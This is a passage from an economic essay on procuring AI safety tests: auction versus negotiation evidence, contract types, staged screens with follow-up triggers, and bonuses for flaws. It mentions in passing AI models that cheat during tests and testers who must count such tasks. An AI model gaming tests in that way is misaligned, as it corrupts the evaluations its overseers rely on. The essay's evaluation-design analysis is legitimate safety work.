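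Bulow and Klemperer's earlier work left out the cost of finding and preparing bidders. Their 2009 paper, *Why Do Sellers (Usually) Prefer Auctions?*, includes that cost and compares an auction with a process in which possible buyers decide one after another whether to enter. The sequential process always wastes less, but the auction usually earns the seller more. In procurement, approaching testers in turn would save small nonprofits the expense of hopeless bids, but the buyer would usually pay a higher price.

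### What talks can add

All of this assumes that the job is the same however the buyer chooses the tester. That is often untrue for a complicated test, because testers are best able to describe the work.

Suppose a government asks for 300 new questions about handling pathogens. An experienced tester may know that the latest models already answer such questions almost perfectly, and that 40 longer planning tasks would show more. It can say so before signing if the contract is negotiated, but in a sealed competition it has a reason to keep quiet, because public buyers usually send their answer to one bidder's question to all the bidders, which would give its idea to its rivals. The tester may do better to bid low for the flawed job and charge for the correction later. If early talks would make the test worth £300,000 more to the buyer and competitive bidding would save £200,000, the buyer should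 negotiate, unless it can find a way to get both benefits.

Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2009), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*, studied private building contracts in Northern California from 1995 to 2000. The owners could choose a builder however they liked, and they negotiated nearly half of these contracts. The study suggests that auctions work badly when projects are complex, designs are incomplete and few bidders are available, and that they stifle communication between the owner and the builder. It is good evidence that people spending their own money often saw a reason to negotiate, but weaker evidence that they were right, because it doesn't examine how their buildings turned out.

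### Evidence from government buying

US agencies often settle for a single bid. Kang and Miller (2021), in *Winning by Default*, studied 6,981 federal contracts for IT and telecommunications, worth about $364,000 each on average. Officials negotiated only 34% of these contracts competitively and chose not to seek competition for the rest. The average contract drew 1.6 bids.

Kang and Miller built a model in which sellers have either low or high costs and officials decide how hard to look for them. They estimated that 94% of sellers were low-cost and that the other 6% would cost about $41,000 more. Competition could therefore save at most about $4,500 per contract on average, while attracting one more seller cost the agency about $1,700. If agencies had to hold sealed-bid auctions, they predicted 4.3 bids per contract but a saving of only $10. Making officials search until they could expect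 at least two bids would cut payments by $950 but add $1,340 in search costs.

The two papers start from different markets, so these results don't necessarily contradict Bulow and Klemperer. An extra bidder is valuable when it might be much cheaper than the first, and most of these sellers had similar costs. When Kang and Miller changed the share of low-cost sellers from 94% to half, the predicted number of bids rose to about 6.5. AI testers probably differ much more than sellers of network equipment, since one may already own a set of tasks that another would have to write. The model also assumes officials negotiate well enough to leave sellers very little profit, but an official buying a first AI safety test is unlikely to know how far a tester's price could fall. The model's estimate of the cost difference between sellers is also imprecise.

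Inviting more bids can also attract suppliers who perform worse. US defence officials normally have to advertise a contract on a government website if they expect it to exceed $25,000. Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker (2026), in *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies*, compared contracts on either side of this threshold, using about 86,000 contracts worth $10,000 to $40,000. Advertising raised the number of bids by roughly 60% and lowered the price at award by 6%, but it also made contracts 7% more likely to run over budget and 8% more likely to finish late.

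The harm occurred mainly in services and complex purchases. It arose mostly because different firms won, not because competition made firms perform worse. Firms that bid only on advertised contracts had slightly lower costs but were considerably more prone to overruns. In the researchers' model, the added overruns on complex purchases outweigh the saving in price. They estimate that advertising nearly all simple purchases and few complex ones would save $104 million a year, or 1.5% of the cost.

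This evidence is the most worrying for anyone who wants to put every AI test out to open tender, but it doesn't transfer directly. Officials almost always gave the contracts in the study to the lowest acceptable quote, whereas Britain's cyber and autonomy competition gave price only a fifth of the marks. The contracts studied were also small, and Carril and colleagues excluded research and development, the category in which Britain's AI Security Institute files most of its tests. On the other hand, a weak safety test might not show up in the data the way delays and overruns do.

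Letting Italian public buyers choose which firms to invite did not worsen the outcomes that researchers could measure, and may have improved them. Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo (2016), in *The effect of discretion on procurement performance*, compared public works just above and below a value threshold, which was €300,000 according to their VoxEU article. Buyers had to hold an open auction in almost all cases above the threshold, but below it they could more easily restrict the auction to firms they had picked. This discretion made the same firm more likely to win repeatedly, and firms that won repeatedly tended to finish sooner.

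However, the Italian results are about restricted auctions. They support letting a buyer choose who can bid, which gives it less freedom than letting it deal with only one firm.

### Which AI tests suit negotiation?

A second serious bidder saves the buyer more than any later one, so a buyer that knows of only one suitable tester should spend some effort looking for another before it starts to negotiate. If it finds only firms that couldn't do the work, a formal competition will achieve little, because the capable tester will probably know who its rivals are and can ask for almost as much as if it had none.

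Requirements for security clearance and access to the model can limit the number of eligible testers, even when many people have the skills. In Kang and Miller's data, officials who chose not to seek competition most often gave patents, copyright or a particular brand as the reason, in 64% of cases. The equivalent in AI testing is permission to use an unreleased model or to work in a classified setting. If only one tester has that permission and the work can't wait, the buyer has to negotiate. But a government can prevent this by clearing several testers in advance. Suppose clearing a second team costs £30,000 and saves £200,000 on one contract. The government would be £170,000 better off, and the clearance might last for several contracts.

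A model's release date can leave no time for a competition. Britain's open competition for chemistry and biology tests took 150 days from the bid deadline to the signed contract, whereas SecureBio had four days to test OpenAI's Astra. Once a new model is ready, a buyer can only hire a tester it already knows, but it can hold a competition months earlier to choose that tester. A developer can also create the urgency itself, because it decides when to release the model and when to start looking for a tester. In Kang and Miller's data, officials cited urgency for only 5% of the contracts they chose not to open to competition.

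The choice depends partly on how easily the buyer can describe the work. A buyer can specify a set number of questions with marking schemes, the recruitment of 200 volunteers, or a repeat of last year's test on this year's model. These jobs resemble the simple purchases that benefited from advertising in the defence data. An open-ended search for ways past a new safeguard, or an investigation of an incident, is closer to the complex purchases. Many projects include both kinds of work. For example, a buyer can negotiate the design of a human trial with a specialist, then invite bids for recruiting the participants and running the sessions.

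Favouritism is the usual objection to giving officials more freedom, and the Italian evidence on it is mixed. *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement* used a confidential database of firms and officials under investigation for corruption, and found that a large increase in discretionary procedures during the 2000s led to only a minimal increase in contracts won by those firms. Some buyers manipulated contract values to stay below the thresholds that would limit their freedom. *Procurement with Manipulation* found that this led to fewer bidders but also to fewer delays and overruns, which suggests that many of these officials were avoiding red tape rather than helping friends. But after a 2011 reform raised the limit for negotiated contracts in Italian municipalities from €500,000 to €1 million, more work went to politically connected firms and the winners were less productive, according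 to a study described in VoxEU's *Public procurement*.

We can learn little from this evidence about AI developers that choose their own testers, because a developer may prefer a lenient report, while an Italian town has no reason to want a bad road. If a developer hires the same tester five times, outsiders can't tell whether the tester is unusually good or unusually agreeable, and measures such as delays and overruns wouldn't help them. A government testing somebody else's model can therefore be trusted with more freedom to negotiate than a developer testing its own.

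### When the first tester has a head start

The winner of the first contract learns how the system behaves, gets to know the staff who control access, and builds software and tasks that only it can use. When the buyer next invites bids, this incumbent may be so far ahead that other testers have little chance of winning.

Suppose the incumbent can do a follow-up test for £400,000, while a newcomer would need £600,000 because it has to build its own tools. If both bid, the incumbent can win at just under £600,000 and make nearly £200,000 in profit. But a newcomer that expects to lose won't spend £10,000 preparing a bid. The incumbent then faces no competition, and if it realises this, only the buyer's maximum limits its price. Even under full and open competition, 35% of contracts in Kang and Miller's wider sample drew just one bid.

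An incumbent does not always deter other bidders. Seventeen rivals bid against Rethink Priorities for Britain's £5 million cyber and autonomy contract, although it was already building hacking exercises for the same institute. Rethink Priorities still won, perhaps because of what it had learned or because it made the best offer. Repeat winners in Italy worked faster, which suggests that buyers may have good reasons to stay with a supplier. Carril and colleagues estimate that US defence officials prefer incumbents even after allowing for price and overruns, a preference that is harder to justify.

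One remedy is for the buyer to own the test code, tasks, marking schemes and records, and to give them to whoever wins the next contract. If this cuts the newcomer's cost to £450,000, the incumbent can no longer charge £600,000 for the follow-up.

The buyer may not save £150,000 overall, though. If several testers compete hard for the first contract, without ownership terms they would bid about £200,000 below cost to win the later profit. Ownership cuts that profit to £50,000, so their first bids rise by £150,000, which cancels the buyer's saving on the follow-up. Ownership saves the most money when the buyer awards the first contract directly, because no rivals force the tester to give up its later profit in advance. But a buyer making a direct award may be in too much of a hurry to ask for these terms.

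Testers also have a legitimate reason to resist giving up their tests. SecureBio can use its Virology Capabilities Test for many clients, and would charge far more for a test it had to give up after one job. A licence is often enough. The tester keeps the test and can sell it elsewhere, while the buyer gets a permanent right to use it and to pass it to another tester under the same secrecy terms. Every extra copy increases the risk that the answers leak to developers.

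For the same reason, a developer that buys a test of its own model shouldn't own the test tasks. The developer could hold the records of access, settings and computing, which would help a new tester get started. An independent body could keep the private tasks for the next tester. No organisation routinely does this for AI tests, so somebody would have to set one up and pay for it.

Planned rotation goes further by making the buyer change testers after a fixed number of contracts. Testers know that the work will end, so they have less to gain from pleasing the client, and newcomers know when to prepare. But the buyer has to pay for each new team to learn the system, which would cost £200,000 per change in this example. Rotation also does little if the developer picks the replacement. Gujarat's three-year limit for audit firms didn't make the audits reliable.

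A cheaper option is to keep a second tester in reserve. The buyer could pay it to repeat a tenth of the incumbent's work on every contract, so that it learns the system and keeps its access. The second tester would then be a serious bidder for the next contract, and the buyer could compare its results with the incumbent's.

### Between sealed bids and a single negotiation

A buyer that wants both advice and competition can talk to several testers before it asks for final prices. In the EU procedure called *competitive dialogue*, the buyer publishes its needs instead of a finished specification and normally invites at least three suppliers. It discusses possible solutions with each supplier separately, then asks for final bids. Britain's competitive flexible procedure lets a buyer design something similar.

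American officials do much the same in an ordinary negotiated purchase. As Kang and Miller describe it, the agency asks for proposals, decides which sellers are worth pursuing and negotiates with each. Sellers can then revise their price, schedule or technical approach before the agency chooses. Every competitive contract among the 6,981 they studied went through this process, so the study compares negotiating with one seller to negotiating with several, and its findings apply less to strict sealed bidding.

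Dialogue works only if testers are willing to share their ideas. If one tester suggests replacing the 300 questions with 40 longer tasks, and the buyer writes this into the final specification, its rivals can bid using an idea they didn't come up with. EU rules forbid the buyer from revealing one participant's solution to the others without its agreement. The buyer can also let each tester bid on its own design and then score the designs for quality, though this makes prices harder to compare. Or it can pay each participant for its design, which makes it fairer to combine the best parts.

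The discussions in a competitive dialogue take time from everyone involved. If three testers each spend £40,000 on staff for the meetings, the £120,000 total would be excessive for SaferAI's £63,542.92 review but reasonable for a £5 million research programme. Competitive dialogue therefore suits large programmes that the buyer can't yet specify and that don't depend on one model's release date.

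*Mini-competitions* among the testers on a framework suit smaller and more urgent jobs. The buyer settles security clearance, confidentiality and the main legal terms with each tester in advance. When a model needs testing, the buyer sends the testers a short brief, answers questions for a day or two, and asks for a price and a plan of a few pages. The buyer can discuss the brief with testers before finalizing it, as long as they all have the same chance to comment.

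Inviting a small group of testers gets the buyer most of the saving. In the earlier example, where the buyer must have the test, inviting five testers achieves about three-quarters of the saving from inviting eighteen. It also takes much less paperwork and makes it more likely that everyone invited can do the work. This is also the closest arrangement to Italy's restricted auctions.

The list of testers is the weak point. Passing RM6200's entry checks, for example, doesn't show that a firm can test for dangerous abilities. A short list of proven specialists would be more useful, but its members would soon get to know one another and could divide the work among themselves instead of competing. The buyer should let new testers apply at any time, publish who received each invitation, and always invite at least one tester that hasn't won a contract recently.

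Sometimes only one tester on the list will have the right skills and be free that week. The buyer then has to negotiate with only that tester, but can use the daily rates and ownership terms the tester agreed to while competing for a place on the list.

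## Should the contract fix a price when the system's risks are unknown?

Even when the buyer and tester agree on a daily rate, neither knows at signing how many days the work will take, because that depends on what the model does during the test. The contract therefore has to specify who pays if the work takes longer than expected.

### Who pays for an overrun?

Under a *fixed-price contract*, the buyer pays an agreed sum whatever the work turns out to cost. Under a *cost-reimbursement contract*, it pays the tester's allowable costs, usually with a fee. Under a *cost-sharing contract*, the two sides split any overrun. One formula covers all of these:

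payment = a + s × cost

Here a is a sum that doesn't change with the cost, and s is the share of the cost that the buyer reimburses, from 0 to 1.

Suppose both sides expect a test to cost £500,000 and agree terms that would give the tester a profit of £40,000. The model then cheats so often that the extra checking raises the cost to £700,000.

| Contract | a | s | Buyer pays if the cost is £500,000 | Buyer pays if the cost is £700,000 | Tester's result at £700,000 |
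|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | £540,000 | 0 | £540,000 | £540,000 | £160,000 loss |
| Cost-sharing | £240,000 | 0.6 | £540,000 | £660,000 | £40,000 loss |
| Cost reimbursement | £40,000 | 1 | £540,000 | £740,000 | £40,000 profit |

The share also affects how hard the tester tries to keep costs down. If it saves £10,000 by scheduling its staff better, it keeps the whole £10,000 under the fixed price, £4,000 under cost-sharing and nothing under cost reimbursement.

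French public transport offers some evidence that the type of contract matters. Gagnepain, Ivaldi and Martimort report that local authorities there use only fixed-price and cost-reimbursement contracts. Gagnepain and Ivaldi found that operators made more effort to cut costs under fixed prices. In a model of the industry in *Incentive regulatory policies* (2002), they also found that reimbursing all costs was worse for society than any of the alternatives they designed for authorities that can't see how efficient an operator is.

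Passengers can see whether the bus came, but the buyer of a safety test often can't see how carefully the tester looked. A tester on a fixed price can save £10,000 just as easily by reading fewer transcripts. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), an account of the research behind that year's economics prize, explains that a fixed price leads to low-cost, low-quality work when customers can't judge quality before they buy and the supplier cares mainly about its current profit. A buyer that cares a great deal about quality should then reimburse more of the cost. This removes a reason to skimp, but it doesn't make a weak team better at elicitation.

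### How much of the cost should the buyer share?

McAfee and McMillan (1986), in *Bidding for Contracts*, worked out the best contract of this form when suppliers compete by sealed bid. The buyer must balance the winner's incentive to limit costs against stronger competition and a fairer division of risk. They found that the best contract never reimburses the whole cost. It can be a fixed price, but usually the buyer and supplier share the cost.

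Cost-sharing strengthens competition because it shrinks the cost advantage one tester has over another. If one tester's costs are £100,000 below its nearest rival's and the buyer reimburses half of all costs, the advantage falls to £50,000, so the cheaper tester can't add as large a mark-up.

Suppose five testers have costs spread evenly between £400,000 and £1 million, as in the earlier auctions, but each can reduce its costs by planning more carefully. Under a fixed price, a tester will find it worthwhile to save £200,000, which takes £100,000 of management time that it can't bill separately. If the buyer reimburses half the cost, the tester will save only £100,000, which takes £25,000 of management time, because beyond that each extra pound saved would cost it more than the 50p it keeps.

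The buyer pays an average of £500,000 under the fixed price and £475,000 if it reimburses half of the tester's costs. The winner is less efficient under cost-sharing, but its profit falls by more than its costs rise. If the buyer reimbursed all costs, every tester would ask for the same fee, and the buyer could no longer tell from the bids which was cheapest. It would have to choose at random and would pay £700,000 on average.

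With eighteen testers, the best share to reimburse in this example drops from 50% to about 16%, because competition already keeps mark-ups small. A buyer with many capable bidders should therefore be more willing to fix the price, provided it can check the quality of the work.

Laffont and Tirole (1985), in *Auctioning Incentive Contracts*, go further and make the share depend on the winning bid. The lower the cost a bidder announces, the larger the share of any overrun it bears. A tester that announces an unrealistically low cost to win the job would then pay for most of the overrun, if it has the money.

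A buyer that deals with only one tester has no rival bids to show whether that tester's costs are high or low. In 1986, Laffont and Tirole proposed offering the supplier a menu of contracts, so that its choice reveals something about its costs. The supplier announces its expected cost, then receives a lump sum plus a share of any cost overrun. Both the lump sum and the share depend on the announcement. The most efficient supplier chooses a fixed price, and the others choose contracts that reimburse part of an overrun.

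Suppose a buyer lets a tester choose between a fixed price of £450,000 and full reimbursement plus a £20,000 fee. The tester is equally likely to be efficient or inefficient. An efficient tester can do the job for £400,000 if it watches its spending and £500,000 if it doesn't. An inefficient one needs £600,000 or £700,000. The efficient tester takes the fixed price and makes £50,000. The inefficient tester would lose £150,000 at that price, so it takes reimbursement.

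With these two contracts on offer, the buyer pays £585,000 on average. A single fixed price would have to be £620,000 to give even the inefficient tester a £20,000 profit. Reimbursing either kind of tester would also cost £620,000 on average, because neither would watch its spending. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites the economist William Rogerson's result that, under certain assumptions, two contracts like these achieve at least three-quarters of what the best possible menu would.

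A tester offered a menu may choose the fixed price because it works efficiently or because it plans to do less work, and the buyer can't tell which from the choice alone. A menu is therefore safer for work the buyer can inspect, such as writing tasks and marking schemes, than for an open-ended search.

### What it costs to change a contract

All these calculations assume the job stays the same after the two sides sign. Bajari and Tadelis (2001) drop that assumption in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*. In their model, the buyer has to pay for a detailed design, and any gaps in it may lead to changes later. A fixed-price supplier has agreed to do only what the specification contains, so for each change the buyer must bargain over a new price with a supplier it can't easily replace. Under cost reimbursement, the supplier does the extra work and bills for it.

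Bajari and Tadelis conclude that cost reimbursement suits complex projects, which are expensive to specify fully, while fixed prices suit simple ones. In a draft of the paper (Bajari and Tadelis 1999), they add that cost reimbursement is better when finishing quickly is more valuable. Both conditions often hold for a test of an unreleased model.

Suppose a fixed price would lead a tester to save £80,000 through better planning, but each change to the job would cost £160,000 in bargaining and delay. If there is a 70% chance of a change, the expected cost of changes is £112,000, which exceeds the saving, so the buyer should reimburse costs instead. Now suppose the buyer could spend £30,000 on a pilot that cut the chance of a change to 20%. The pilot and the remaining changes would cost £62,000 on average, so the fixed price would be better. If the pilot cost £60,000 because the model was harder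 to understand, the total would be £92,000 and cost reimbursement would be better.

*Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2014) estimates that adapting highway paving contracts in California cost 7.5% to 14% of the winning bid. These *adaptation costs* include disruption to the work, haggling and disputes, but not the extra work itself. They were much larger than the mark-ups bidders gained from private information and weak competition, which are the focus of most research on auctions.

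Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2007) explain the method in an earlier draft, which covers 414 contracts and 1,938 bids from 1999 and 2000. If a contractor expects the state to pay it an extra dollar for work it has already priced, competition should lead it to lower its bid by a dollar. Contractors instead bid higher on jobs where the state later made such payments, so changes seem to have cost them more than they brought in. The researchers estimate adaptation costs of about $2 for each dollar the state later paid for extra work, and more than $6 for each dollar it deducted for late or faulty work, perhaps because an accusation of poor work leads to a more bitter dispute.

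Difficult sites might cause both high bids and many changes, which would exaggerate these estimates. To address this, the researchers used differences in how readily the state's supervising engineers approve changes, and got similar results. They also acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate adaptation costs from the cost of extra work, so the $2 figure is less certain than it looks.

California's road contracts set a price for each ton of asphalt or yard of pavement rather than a single price for the whole job. The state could reopen a price if the quantity differed from the estimate by 25% or more, or by less if the price was unusual. A contract for AI testing could likewise set a price for each attempt and each hour of checking. But a tester that raises its token limit tenfold will go far beyond a 25% margin, so the buyer would still have to negotiate unless the contract already covered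 much larger quantities.

### The American preference for fixed prices

In the White House's *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting*, an executive order of 30 April 2026, President Trump made fixed-price contracts the default for US federal agencies, citing unpredictable costs and weak incentives. According to the National Law Review's *Executive Order Directs Agencies to Default to Fixed-Price (and Performance-Based) Contracting*, officials must justify any other kind of contract in writing. At most agencies, the agency head must also approve such a contract if it is worth more than $10 million, though some research and development is exempt from this approval.

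The order probably changes little for NIST's tests of chemical and biological capabilities, which have a $3 million ceiling. *Fixed Price, First Choice* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, points out that federal law already prohibited cost-reimbursement contracts for commercial services, and NIST bought its tests under commercial rules. The firm also warns that uncertainty remains under a fixed price when the requirements are still changing, so the supplier has to include it in the price.

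There is surprisingly little evidence that the American policy saves money. The Defense Department increased its use of *fixed-price incentive contracts*, which typically share overruns up to a ceiling, from 17% of spending on major weapons programmes in 2010 to 49% in 2019. It never formally assessed whether costs or delivery times improved, according to the National Law Review's *Is This the End of Cost-Type Contracting?*

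Public buyers also have fewer types of contract to choose from than private buyers. In *Public procurement design*, Tadelis (2012) reviews research suggesting that private buyers benefit from their wider choice, and argues for giving public officials more choice too.

Under a July 2026 revision to the American procurement rules, agencies should consider fixed prices for parts of a job when they can't fix the price of the whole, according to the National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Implements Fixed-Price Contracting Preference Under FAR Part 16* (2026). This suits AI safety testing well because the work can often be split into a short investigation and a longer one, and the buyer won't know whether it needs the longer one until it has seen the results of the first.

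### A test in two stages

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model could help someone attack a power grid. A first screen costs £200,000. There is a 20% chance that it shows warning signs, in which case a proper follow-up would cost another £1.5 million. The follow-up therefore adds £300,000 on average, bringing the expected total to £500,000.

A tester on a single fixed price of £500,000 would break even over many such jobs. On any one job, it makes £300,000 if the screen is clear and loses £1.2 million if it has to do the follow-up. A tester that sees the warning signs is therefore £1.5 million better off if it overlooks them. It could do this without lying, by calling the results inconclusive or by spending £100,000 on a token follow-up and reporting that it found nothing definite.

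Competition makes the problem worse, because a tester that doesn't intend to investigate can bid just over £200,000, which an honest tester can't match. The buyer would then learn from the winning bid roughly what the screen costs, but not the cost of the job it thought it was buying.

Honest testers can mislead the buyer too. If three testers put the chance of warning signs at 10%, 20% and 30%, they need £350,000, £500,000 and £650,000 to break even, so the lowest bid comes from the tester that least expects to find warning signs. Here the winner's curse affects how suspicious the winner is of the system, as well as its profit.

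Under a *staged contract*, the buyer pays £200,000 for the screen, and another £1.5 million only if the follow-up goes ahead. The average cost is still £500,000, but the tester no longer gains by overlooking the signs. The two sides also don't have to agree on how likely the signs are, and bids for the screen reflect only its own cost.

The tester may now have a reason to exaggerate. If the price of the follow-up includes a 10% profit, each warning earns the tester £150,000 and gives its staff several months of work. If another 20% of screens produce ambiguous results and the tester reports them all as warnings, the buyer pays for twice as many follow-ups, which adds £330,000 to the average cost.

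The buyer could reduce this temptation by paying a larger profit on the screen and only the costs of the follow-up. But if the tester could earn more by putting its staff on other projects, it would again be better off finding nothing. The profit on the follow-up should roughly match what the tester could make elsewhere, which is hard for a buyer to judge.

### Who decides whether to continue?

The contract can set a trigger for the follow-up in advance. For example, the screen might have 20 tasks, and the follow-up would start automatically if the model completed at least four. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30% chance of completing each task and a harmless one has a 10% chance. This trigger would catch 89% of dangerous models but also send 13% of harmless ones to a follow-up.

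If the trigger were three tasks instead, it would catch 96% of dangerous models and send 32% of harmless ones to a follow-up. If one model in eight is dangerous, the lower trigger adds about £263,000 to the average cost of a test and catches one more dangerous model in every 112 tests. That is worthwhile only if the buyer values catching a dangerous model at more than about £29 million. Choosing the trigger therefore requires a judgement about harm, which the buyer should make rather than the tester.

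A tester can still influence whether the model reaches the trigger. The tester could stop after the model completes three tasks, when a larger token limit would have produced a fourth, or keep retrying until the model completes another. The contract should fix the token limit and the number of attempts, and specify how to count a task on which the model cheated. A model might also do something alarming that no task measures, so the tester needs a way to report it that doesn't depend on the score.

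Hiring a different tester for the follow-up removes the first tester's financial reason to exaggerate. If a new team needs £200,000 to learn the system, the buyer spends an extra £40,000 on average, because it needs that team only one time in five. That is much less than the £330,000 that exaggeration cost in the example. If the model's release is a week away, the delay from bringing in a new team may be a bigger problem than the money, though the buyer can shorten it by arranging the second team's access before the screen starts.

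A separate tester is less help with unreported warnings, because it never receives screens reported as clear. The buyer could ask it to repeat one in ten of those screens, at an average cost of £16,000. The two testers might also send each other work, a real risk in a field where most people know each other. A buyer with three or more qualified testers could reduce this risk by choosing the follow-up team at random.

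The buyer can also read the transcripts and decide whether to order a follow-up. A government with its own experts is well placed to do this, since it gains nothing from an unnecessary follow-up. A developer has a stronger reason than the tester to decide that the signs mean nothing, because a follow-up would cost it £1.5 million and might delay a product. When the developer is the buyer, it would be safer to let it start a follow-up below the trigger but not cancel one above it.

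### What the right to continue is worth

A staged contract lets the buyer see the results of an initial screen before deciding whether to pay for follow-up testing. The value of this option depends on how dangerous the buyer thought the model was before the screen.

Suppose the screen flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, and the £1.5 million follow-up always gives the right answer. If confirming a real danger before release is worth £10 million to the buyer, it should pay for the follow-up after a warning only if it then thinks the chance of real danger is above 15%.

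| Buyer's belief before the screen that the model is dangerous | Chance of a warning | Belief after a warning | Average value of the option to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 8% | £0 |
| 5% | 14% | 32% | £240,000 |
| 12.5% | 20% | 56% | £825,000 |
| 50% | 50% | 90% | £3.75 million |

The last column is the chance of a warning multiplied by the average gain from a follow-up. In the main example, a belief of 12.5% produces a 20% chance of a warning. A follow-up then has a 56% chance of confirming a danger worth £10 million, and gains the buyer about £4.1 million on average after its cost. Multiplying that gain by the 20% chance of a warning gives £825,000.

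If the buyer puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 1%, the option is worthless, because even after a warning the buyer would think the model was probably harmless. The screen costs £200,000, so it is worth commissioning only if the buyer puts that chance at about 4.5% or more. Above about 52%, the buyer would do better to skip the screen and pay for the full investigation at once.

Nobody can say precisely how likely a new kind of model is to be dangerous, but the buyer often doesn't need a precise estimate. Two officials who put the probability at 5% and 12.5% would both pay for the initial screen and both continue testing after a warning, so they can sign a staged contract without settling their disagreement. To set a single fixed price, they would have to agree with each other and with the tester on how likely follow-up testing was.

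The option is also worth less to a buyer that can't act on the result. If a government can't delay the release and values confirming a danger at only £2 million, it shouldn't pay £1.5 million for a follow-up with a 56% chance of confirming one.

### On-demand work, ceilings and retests

A buyer that expects to need many tests, of models that don't exist yet, can leave the quantity of work open, as the European Commission did for the complex evaluations that its suppliers carry out on demand. Other industries have a similar arrangement called a *requirements contract*, in which the buyer agrees to get all it needs of a product from one supplier for a set time. The usual explanation for such contracts is that the buyer wants to be certain of the price but doesn't know how much it will need. Rasmusen argues that this explanation fails if transaction costs are low. They are high for an urgent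 test, because agreeing on security, secrecy and price could take longer than the test itself.

When work is ordered on demand, the tester bears the cost of waiting. If a specialist team costs £40,000 a month, a tester that keeps it free for three months loses up to £120,000 when no order comes. The tester will either add this cost to the price of the orders it gets or take other work and be busy when the buyer calls. With a *retainer*, a regular payment for being available, the buyer pays for this time directly. The buyer can also ask for less than full availability, such as two biologists at ten days' notice.

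A buyer that reimburses costs usually sets a ceiling on the total to protect its budget. But a tester that has spent £1.45 million under a £1.5 million ceiling will soon be working at its own expense, so it has the same reason to stop as a tester on a fixed price.

The contract could require the tester, once it has spent three-quarters of the ceiling, to report what it has found, what it hasn't yet tried, and what it would do with another £100,000. The buyer could then raise the ceiling for a stated reason, whereas Britain's cyber and autonomy contract grew to twice its estimate without one.

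An *extension option*, like the one in Britain's chemistry and biology contract, lets the buyer extend a contract on terms both sides agreed at the start. The option is most useful if those terms include the price. Otherwise the buyer has to negotiate with a tester that knows how expensive it would be to replace. A fixed future price puts the risk of rising salaries on the tester, which will charge for it, so the option shouldn't run for many years without a price adjustment.

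Developers change their models often, so the buyer should also agree a price for retests. A flat price for the whole retest can give the tester a reason to test the new model less thoroughly. Suppose repeating last year's test takes £60,000 of staff time and £20,000 of computing on the old model, but the new model keeps improving with more tokens, so testing it properly takes £80,000 of computing. At a flat price of £80,000, the tester would lose £60,000 by testing the new model properly, so it has a reason to keep last year's token limit. The buyer can avoid this by fixing the price of the staff time and reimbursing the computing costs, which it can check against the computing supplier's bills.

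Not every new version needs a full retest. At £80,000 each, monthly retests would cost £960,000 a year. A buyer could instead pay £10,000 a month to run a small sample of the tasks. It would then order a full retest if the score rises by more than an agreed amount or if the developer changes the safeguards. The small sample might miss a danger that the old tasks never measured, so the buyer should also order a full retest at least once or twice a year.

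The buyer should commit to the retest price for long enough that the tester can profit from investing in cheaper retests. Suppose a tester could spend £50,000 on software that saves £30,000 on each retest. If the price holds for four retests, the tester gains £70,000. If the buyer cuts the price after seeing the saving on the first retest, the tester recovers only £30,000, so it won't build the software. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes the same problem in regulated industries, where firms hold back investment because they expect the regulator to take the benefit.

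### Does open-ended payment invite padding?

Critics of cost reimbursement reasonably argue that a tester that can bill for every hour may bill for too many. The tester can nearly always justify one more experiment when investigating an AI system.

Bougheas and Worrall (2001), in *Cost Padding in Regulated Monopolies*, model a firm that can inflate its costs to get a larger reimbursement. They find that even the best scheme allows some padding, because allowing it reduces the profits the regulator has to leave to low-cost firms. High-cost firms pad more. When checking total costs is expensive, low-cost firms get a fixed price and don't pad. This supports fixed prices where they are safe, but it also suggests that a buyer who insists on no padding will overpay in some other way.

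If the tester in the two-stage example pads the price of the follow-up by 15%, the buyer pays £225,000 more when a follow-up happens, or £45,000 more on average. If a tester on a single fixed price overlooks the warning signs, the buyer loses an option worth £825,000 on average, assuming it thinks one model in eight is dangerous. Padding would have to be far higher than 15% for the fixed price to be the better deal.

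Padding is also easier to detect than stopping the search too early. An auditor can compare timesheets and invoices with the saved transcripts and the number of tokens used. A tester that stops too early leaves a short record that looks much like the record of a harmless model. The buyer can also prevent some padding by paying the computing supplier directly.

This defence of cost reimbursement is much weaker for work that the buyer can specify and inspect. If a government wants 300 questions with marking schemes, it can pay a fixed price and reject the bad ones. Reimbursing costs would only encourage the tester to take longer. The same applies to recruiting volunteers or rerunning an unchanged test. Most large programmes include some of this work, so the buyer can fix the price of those parts and reimburse the costs of the search and the follow-up, up to a ceiling.

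## Should testers be paid for what they find?

Reimbursing a tester's costs removes one reason to stop searching early but doesn't give the tester a reason to search well. A flat fee pays the same for a careful search as for a lazy one, and either can end in a report of "nothing found". One remedy is a bonus for each serious flaw the tester finds.

### How large must the bonus be?

Suppose a system has a serious flaw with probability p. A tester that searches properly finds an existing flaw with probability q, and the search costs it k. If the buyer offers a bonus B for the flaw, searching is worthwhile only if

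pqB > k

If a search costs £20,000, 40% of systems have the flaw and a proper search finds it half the time, the tester wins the bonus one time in five. The bonus therefore has to exceed £100,000 for the tester to profit on average. If safeguards improve until only 10% of systems have the flaw, the bonus for the same search has to exceed £400,000, and at 1% it has to exceed £4 million.

At these minimum bonuses, the buyer always pays £20,000 on average, because it pays the larger bonuses less often. But the larger bonuses are riskier for both sides. At 1%, the tester would earn no bonus in 199 jobs out of 200, and the buyer would occasionally owe £4 million. Adding a flat fee would keep the tester in business, but it wouldn't affect the decision to search, because the tester gets the fee whether or not it searches.

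The bonus needed to justify another search also rises within a single job, because each failed search makes a flaw less likely. After one failure, the chance that a flaw exists falls from 40% to 25%, and the bonus must exceed £160,000 to justify a second search. After two failures, the chance is 14%, and a third search requires a bonus of more than £280,000. Offering £280,000 from the start would cost the buyer £98,000 on average, for searches that cost the tester an average of £50,000. Raising the bonus in steps would be cheaper, but a tester that found the flaw early could hide it until the bonus rose.

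OpenAI's bounty for ordinary software vulnerabilities partly addresses the risk that researchers will hold findings back in the hope of higher rewards. In November, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026), the company more than quadrupled its typical rewards for all but minor flaws and topped up bounties it had awarded in the previous 30 days. Researchers who expect such top-ups have less to gain from waiting.

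### Bounties in practice

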